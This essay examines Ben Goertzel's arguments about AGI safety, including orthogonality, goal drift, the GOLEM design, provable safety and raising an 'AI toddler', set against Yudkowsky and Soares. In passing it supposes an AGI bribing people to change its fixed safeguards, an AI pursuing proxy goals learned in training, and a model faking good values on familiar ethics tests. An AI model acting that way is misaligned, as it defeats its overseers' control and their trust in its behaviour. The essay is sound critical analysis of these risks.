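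By 2015 Goertzel accepted that good goals drift too, so his disagreement with the Scary Idea depended heavily on whether an AGI that doesn't share human values would leave people alone. He suggested that very advanced AGIs might find some other playground that humans can't detect. He wrote that we can't know, any more than ants can predict whether human settlers on a new continent will destroy their colonies. The comparison isn't reassuring, because people rarely consider ants when they build.

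The review also contains a new argument against goal protection. An AGI that can design any successor it likes has more options than one whose successors must share its goals. In a struggle between AGIs, the winners might therefore be those that don't care about keeping their goals. This is a good reason to doubt that every powerful AGI would protect its goals. But if the most powerful successor wins regardless of what it wants, humans are hardly any safer. Goertzel thought such a struggle wasn't very likely.

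Goertzel preferred to think of intelligence as "open-ended", a term he took from the researchers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas. An open-ended mind revises its goals as it interacts with the world, much as a growing child becomes interested in fundamentally different things. He expected even OpenCog, which he described as far more goal-driven than any human, to treat its formal goals only as a guide.

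### The answer to "Everyone Dies"

Goertzel's next major reply, published on 1 October 2025, was to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Goertzel says that his 2010 post had "largely the same upshot". He restates the interdependency thesis, granting that a superintelligence could in theory understand the universe deeply while pursuing narrow-minded, psychopathic goals, but seeing no rational reason to think this likely.

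The book's thesis is more confident about the outcome than the Scary Idea, but it covers fewer systems. In a sentence that Lawfare, a legal affairs website, quotes from the book, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. This prediction does not apply to a superintelligence built by a new and much better understood method, even without a proof of safety.

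A reader pointed out this limit in a comment under the essay in which Goertzel accused the book of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. The reader agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that neural networks can't be made safe enough, and wanted researchers to build AGI in some other way. Goertzel is trying something similar. He thinks large language models lack the design needed for human-level AGI, and he is building Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, very differently. Read literally, the book's thesis might not apply to Hyperon, though Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that its designers still rely on the present understanding of AI.

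The narrower thesis also avoids Goertzel's old objection, which he repeats in the essay, that nobody will build a random mind. Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about the minds that companies are trying to build, so their case depends on how training gives those systems their goals.

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the online magazine The Argument, concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares's book proves "a fair bit less than what it states". The reviewer complains that they barely defend one of their main assumptions, that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals of its own. The assumption also matters for instrumental convergence, because Bostrom's argument about survival starts with an agent whose goal extends into the future.

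The reviewer shares Goertzel's doubts about the argument but not his enthusiasm for the project, and finds it outrageous that anyone is trying to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban, and Goertzel accuses them of fearmongering.

Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI appear not to have replied publicly to the essay. The book's online supplement doesn't name Goertzel, but it covers his arguments about goals. In *Orthogonality*, one of its pages, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed their family. That person would keep making cubes even though cubes are boring. The calculations that person uses to make cubes could also directly control another mind's actions, and that mind would make cubes without needing any further reason.

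Yudkowsky and Soares add that the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply anything about how easy or hard it is to create an AI with a particular goal. Goertzel accepts that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree with him that this doesn't settle what will happen in practice, so the two sides have little left to argue about on orthogonality itself.

### Compassion in animals

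Goertzel's main evidence for a practical link comes from animals. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms, he writes, and they also tend to show more compassion and warmth. Humans have a broader scope of compassion than most other mammals, because greater intelligence lets them empathize with creatures unlike themselves. (He thinks language models already show a limited link between intelligence and values as well.)

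The obvious reply is that evolution explains both. Bostrom noted in 2012 that an intelligent social species might evolve motives such as loyalty to its group, but an artificial mind need not have any of them. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar answer in *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, another page of their supplement. They accept that at least some people grow kinder as they learn and reflect, but see this as a contingent fact about humans, not "an iron law of computer science".

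Comparing mammals with reptiles can't show whether intelligence makes animals more caring. Mammal mothers feed their young, so natural selection would have favored caring in them whether or not intelligence has that effect. An intelligent animal with little social life would be a better test. Octopuses are good at solving puzzles and mostly live alone, and they aren't known for compassion. This is only one example, but it fits the evolutionary explanation better than Goertzel's.

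His point about humans is stronger. Caring about whales or distant strangers seems to require imagining lives very different from your own, and intelligence helps with that. But this only shows that intelligence can extend existing compassion, so it doesn't apply to a mind that started with none.

The evolutionary reply also weakens some arguments for doom. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich find the argument that natural selection will give AIs the drives for dominance and self-preservation typical of evolved creatures unconvincing as it stands. This supports Goertzel's suspicion that some of his opponents are projecting animal motives onto machines. But if AIs won't inherit our ruthlessness because they didn't evolve as we did, we can't expect them to inherit our kindness either.

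Goertzel could answer that an AGI raised as he proposes would have a social history of its own. That might work. But its compassion would then come from its design and upbringing, and greater intelligence alone would not produce it.

### Many builders

Goertzel also hopes to make AGI safer by spreading control of it among many people. In 2015 he was alarmed by Bostrom's suggestion that an international project to build superintelligence should be tightly controlled, perhaps with its scientists physically isolated from the world. He preferred open-source development, in which anyone can read and improve the code. By 2025 he was building decentralized platforms for AI through SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance. He argues that an AGI is much less likely to have narrow, destructive goals if thousands or millions of different people help to develop and govern it.

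Goertzel admitted in 2015 that terrorists or a dictator could copy open-source code and do terrible things with it. He strongly suspected they would progress more slowly than the wider technical community. He also guessed that several AGIs in balance would be safer than one, though he called this open to debate.

Decentralisation is a sensible protection against one company or government deciding what an AGI is for. But it doesn't ensure that the AGI will adopt the goals its many builders choose. If getting it to adopt them is the hard part, open development lets more people work on that problem, but it also makes it possible for more people to build an AGI before it is solved.

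## Proving an AI safe or teaching it values

According to the Scary Idea, an AGI is acceptable only if its design is provably safe. Goertzel doubted that anyone could produce such a design, and without one, a believer in the Scary Idea would have no acceptable way to build an AGI. He wanted to build simple systems, teach them good values, and study how they turned out.

### What a proof could cover

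In his Scary Idea post, Goertzel pointed out that mathematical proofs about computers describe ideal machines rather than physical ones. Physicists sometimes revise their laws, so a proof that relies on today's physics might become irrelevant. He added that aliens might be waiting for us to reach an IQ of 333 before they eat us, and that no formal proof could rule this out.

The possibility of aliens would defeat any safety case, though, including an engineer's calculation that a bridge will hold a truck. Yudkowsky also wanted a narrower proof than Goertzel's objection implies. Goertzel had quoted him in a March 2010 blog post, *Chinese Parent Theorem*, as saying that the proof "isn't proof of a physically good outcome". It would cover only the AI's thinking, showing that the AI would try to maximize a certain goal given its beliefs and would preserve this property whenever it rewrote itself.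 New physics would do little damage to such a proof. But the proof would establish much less than safety, since an AI could perfectly preserve the wrong goal.

Goertzel's better objection is that nobody knows how to write down the right goal. A proof that a system will always pursue a goal is little use unless that goal captures what people mean by safety or friendliness. He thought people grasp human values mostly through habit, empathy and remembered experience, and much less through explicit rules. Yudkowsky had proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI works out what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better. Goertzel called this "incredibly infeasible" in 2010, though by 2024 he thought AGIs refining their values alongside many different communities might come fairly close to it.

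He also suspected that a highly intelligent system with realistic computing resources has to be partly unpredictable. That is plausible, but it doesn't rule out proof. A programmer can prove that a strong chess program will never make an illegal move without being able to predict which moves it will make, because the rules of chess define an illegal move exactly. The real obstacle to proving an AI safe is still that nobody has an equally exact definition of harming people.

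### GOLEM

Goertzel thought his GOLEM design (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture) came closer to a provably safe AGI than anything SIAI had made public. In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) describes a structure that engineers could wrap around many kinds of AGI, and argues informally that the resulting system might keep its original goals while radically improving its intelligence.

The March 2010 post contains what appears to be an early version. A goal evaluator sits outside the rest of the system and scores possible futures by how well they fulfil the goal. A predictor estimates how likely a candidate program is to bring about each future, and a tester checks the predictor against records of the past. A searcher looks for new candidates. A fixed "metaprogram" runs the whole process and puts the program with the highest expected score in charge:

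expected score of P = sum over all futures W of (chance that P leads to W) × (score of W)

The goal includes keeping this structure in place, so a future without it gets a lower score. Suppose the present program has a 90% chance of reaching a future worth 10 points and otherwise gets nothing. Its expected score is 0.9 × 10 = 9. A rewrite might make the system more capable and give it a 50% chance of reaching a future worth 16 points, but also a 50% chance of losing the goal evaluator and getting nothing. The rewrite's expected score is 0.5 × 16 = 8, so the system rejects it. If the better future were worth 20 points, the rewrite's expected score would be 10, and the system would accept it. The penalty for losing the evaluator therefore has to be large enough to outweigh any gain in ability.

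Goertzel conjectured that his system would keep its structure as long as its evaluator did its job and nobody tampered with the hardware, and he thought this could very likely be proved. He named the conjecture after a friend's joke that his machine needed a traditional Chinese parent to keep nagging it about its original goals. He started on a proof but got distracted by more practical matters. Even a finished proof would not have solved what he called the really hard problem of building an evaluator that keeps to the spirit of the original goals as the world changes.

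In October he called GOLEM "horribly computationally inefficient" and ruled out building it soon. He gave no figure, but a related design he discussed in *Will Decreasing Scarcity Allow us to Approach an Optimal (Meta-)Society?* shows how much computation such designs can require. AIXI, devised by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, chooses each action by searching all possible programs, which takes infinite computing power. A cut-down version considers only programs below a certain length and running time. Even so, there are 2^100 possible programs of 100 bits, or about 10^30. A computer that tested a trillion of them every second would need 40 billion years. A practical GOLEM would have to take shortcuts in its search, and Goertzel told a commenter that he didn't know how much you would then have to assume to prove anything interesting.

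He later turned against fixed components like the ones in this design. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he argues that an AGI's adaptable parts will often find ways around its unchangeable ones, and that the AGI could ask or bribe someone to change them. He would rather give the AGI "metagoals", goals about how its other goals may change.

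Some of these metagoals rely on a piece of mathematics called the contraction mapping theorem. Let F stand for one round of self-modification, and let d measure how far apart two versions of the system are. Suppose there is a number c below 1 such that, for any two versions x and y,

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

Repeated rounds then bring the system ever closer to a single stable point. With c = 1/2, two versions that start 8 units apart are at most 4 apart after one round, then 2, then 1. But this also means the system ends up at the same point wherever it starts. The theorem guarantees that the goals settle down, but not that they settle on what the programmers wanted. Goertzel only sketches his proofs, and he doesn't expect anyone to solve the problem fully in a general and realistic way.

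In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, Goertzel said he had convinced himself that a superintelligence could very probably keep beneficial goals as it rewrote itself, since it might be able to simulate the effects of a change before making it. He couldn't show the same for a system barely at the human level. This gap matters because an AGI has to pass through that stage before it becomes a superintelligence. If its goals go wrong on the way, the superintelligence will keep the bad goals.

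### Guaranteed Safe AI

Other researchers were more hopeful about proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a family of methods for giving AI systems "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". Their co-authors included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Steve Omohundro, whose work on AI drives Muehlhauser had cited against Goertzel.

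*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects the outside world. A safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The proposal makes the assumptions behind a proof explicit so that people can inspect them, but the guarantee is still only as good as the model. Suppose the verifier shows that the chance of disaster is at most one in a million if the model is accurate, but there is a 5% chance that the model leaves out something important. Then we know only that the overall chance of disaster is at most about 5%. This is Goertzel's old objection, but putting a number on it is useful because it helps engineers see that they should work on the model.

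Goertzel responded on 21 May 2024 with a post called *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept*. In 2010 he had mainly doubted that provable safety was feasible, but now he called the concept itself potentially dangerous. A later defence of the approach, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, names critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive, so Goertzel's post doesn't seem to have become central to the debate.

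He discussed the subject with Omohundro that June. *Guaranteed Safe AI Systems* (Hiller, 2024), a short summary on a blockchain news site, reports that Goertzel doubted people could carry out such a scheme across a decentralized technology industry. He thought the hardware and software might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Omohundro replied that AI was getting better at proving theorems, and that secure systems might become cheaper than insecure ones because they have fewer bugs.

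By 2026 Goertzel agreed that language models were pretty good at writing formal proofs. He told Shapira that the bottleneck was that there was no workable formal description of the human world. He also thought it would be a very good idea to replace the world's software with formally verified software, as Omohundro had suggested, but he wasn't convinced this would guarantee protection against a rogue AGI.

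### Raising an AGI toddler

Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that anyone could guarantee a friendly AGI. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, they instead looked for ways to make one more probable.

Goertzel's plan started with an AI toddler. His design, CogPrime, was supposed to let a robot or virtual character respond sensibly to the request "Build me something surprising out of blocks," which takes language, planning and some idea of what surprises people. Researchers would teach and study the toddler, then use it as a platform for more advanced systems.

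An AGI's makers would have to give it some initial goals. In 2012 Goertzel described these only as Friendly-looking, but in 2026 he told Shapira that the top-level goals should include compassion and benefit to others. He pictured good values as an "attractor basin", a region from which a changing system tends to move toward the same end, and he wanted the AGI to start inside it. He expected the AGI to learn what compassion means by working with people on beneficial things as it matured, rather than from an exact definition written by programmers.

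In 2015 Goertzel turned this hope into two claims. His value learning thesis is that an AGI will probably adopt human values genuinely if people teach it interactively while its intelligence rises toward the human level. In his value evolution thesis, he suggests that an AGI that starts with human-like values and keeps modifying itself will end up with roughly the same values as humans who kept enhancing their own minds.

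The plan can therefore succeed even if the AGI's original values don't last. This fits Goertzel's admission around the same time that a self-modifying AGI's goals will probably drift. But that is reassuring only if you would be happy with wherever the enhanced humans ended up. Goertzel also didn't claim to have proved either thesis.

### What Goertzel's teams built

In October 2010 Goertzel estimated that his teams had implemented about 40% of CogPrime, "depending on how you measure it". He warned that 40% of a brain doesn't have 40% of a brain's abilities. His company Novamente had also chosen which parts to build largely to suit its commercial projects. With the $25 million he wanted, he expected to have an AI toddler in about five years, but said it might take three or as many as eight. The money he could more or less count on would pay for a handful of people for two years.

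He had not announced such a toddler by 2026, so he still lacked the system he wanted to study. This doesn't refute his forecast, which depended on money he didn't have. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) explains that OpenCog began when hardware and data were too limited for rapid experimentation, so progress came largely from thinking about the nature of intelligence. OpenCog therefore also relied heavily on theory, although Goertzel had doubted that theory alone was the best way to make AGI ethical.

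Its successor, Hyperon, has got further. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, a 2026 post, Goertzel says that Hyperon now has infrastructure for running its different kinds of AI on networks of powerful machines. His team has also built OmegaClaw, an experimental agent that combines a language model with a symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code while chatting with a user. Sometimes it completely misreads what the user wants and does the wrong thing. It has also broken itself by rewriting its code, so the team now has it test changes on a clone first.

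In 2010 Goertzel hoped to collect observations like these, but these concern blunders and reveal little about values. When he spoke to Shapira, the team hadn't yet added the goal system that is supposed to make OmegaClaw beneficial, and planned to begin experiments in the autumn. There appears to be no published test of whether any OpenCog or Hyperon system has learned human values from its teachers.

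### Studying early systems first

Goertzel set out a four-stage plan in the Scary Idea post:

1. Build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot butlers.
2. Study their ethics as well as their thinking.
3. Develop a theory of AGI intelligence and ethics from the results.
4. Decide collectively what to do next, which might mean building a superhuman AGI, pausing, or building an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity.

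Safety research trails capability at each early step of this plan, because nobody can study a toddler AGI's ethics before one exists. But it has to catch up before anyone builds a superhuman AGI. Engineers learn about most machines by building and studying early versions, which works well when people survive the early failures. Progress has to be gradual enough for people to learn from each system, and they have to be able to stop if they don't like what they learn.

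Goertzel told Shapira that he now expects human-level AGI around 2029 and a significantly superhuman system six to twelve months later. Researchers can learn from weaker systems before then, but they would have a year at most to find out whether their theory still works at the human level. Goertzel hopes that the AGI will be cautious about upgrading itself, as he would be about taking a soldering iron to his own brain. When Shapira asked about an imaginary dial that would make every AI breakthrough arrive in half the time, Goertzel said he would turn it up because he thinks his group can get to AGI first. Turning it up would also halve the time for studying each system before the next one arrives.

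Stopping looks even harder. In the post where he lists a pause as an option, Goertzel also predicts that humanity is "not going to voluntarily halt technological progress". Both statements could be right if people ignore speculative warnings but respond to evidence from real systems. Goertzel expected the later decision to rest on far better knowledge, but he gave no reason to think that people would act on it. An impressive AGI toddler would also give companies and governments a better reason to race. Without a pause, his remaining options are to go ahead or to build the AI Nanny, which would itself be a powerful AGI that people had to trust.

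By 2026 Goertzel was arguing that a pause would be almost impossible to enforce. Anthropic had called for an option to slow or pause AI development, with labs in several countries able to check that the others had stopped. Goertzel replied that this makes sense only if advanced AI needs huge, easily identified computing centers. He is designing Hyperon to run on ordinary machines around the world, with no central owner. If it works, inspectors will have no obvious place to look. Hyperon would therefore make a decision to stop harder to carry out, even though Goertzel's 2010 plan ends with humanity deciding whether to go on.

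### Nature and upbringing

Goertzel compares teaching an AGI to raising children, and he told Shapira that his three adult children are pretty nice people. Frank Adamek objected that what a mind can learn depends on the mind, and gave the example of a tiger cub, which will grow up to be a tiger however lovingly you raise it.

Goertzel accepts much of this. When Shapira suggested that some of a child's compassion might be built in, he agreed that the capacity for it is, and said that a loving upbringing brings it out. An AGI would likewise need the right design before teaching could work. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that good parenting isn't enough. Somebody first has to build a machine with a capacity for compassion, which human parents don't have to do because natural selection already produced that capacity in humans.

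Yudkowsky and Soares make a related argument about modern AI in their 2025 book. Engineers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behavior scores well, rather than by writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behavior during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favored ancestors who passed on their genes and left them with a taste for sugar, a useful source of energy. People then invented artificial sweeteners, which satisfy the taste without providing the energy. An AI might similarly come to want something that coincided with high scores in training, and pursue it in unexpected ways once it had more options.

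Human trainers have an advantage over evolution because they can look for such problems and change the training. But they have to notice a problem first, which would also be difficult for Goertzel's teachers. A toddler AGI that shares its blocks might care about the other children, or it might just have learned that sharing earns praise.

### Evidence from language models

Goertzel wrote in 2025 that the ability to influence language models through training "hints that value learning is tractable". These models are very different from the AGI he wants to build, but researchers can already experiment on them. The important question is whether the training changes more than the behavior it directly targets.

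A model's good behavior in situations like those in its training doesn't show that it has learned good values. It may have learned a general concern for people, or only what a good answer looks like in those situations. The second stage of Goertzel's plan has the same problem, since an AGI could do well on a familiar ethics test without having learned much about ethics.

Further training can also undo earlier training, as Goertzel points out in his 2026 post arguing against OpenAI's promise to favor defensive uses of AI. He says anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers set by its training, can fine-tune it to stop favoring defense. If so, the trainability that gave him hope in 2025 is also a reason to doubt that taught values will last.

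Goertzel thinks Hyperon's decentralized design would be safer than letting anyone download a neural model's weights. But a system that can learn good values from its teachers might also learn bad ones from other people.

The word "hints" was therefore apt. Training clearly changes how language models behave, but that doesn't show that it gives them values that hold up in new situations or survive further training. Goertzel could reply that language models have the wrong design, so their failures aren't evidence against Hyperon. But then their successes wouldn't be evidence for it either, and he cited them himself. He also can't dismiss the failures entirely, because OmegaClaw contains a language model.
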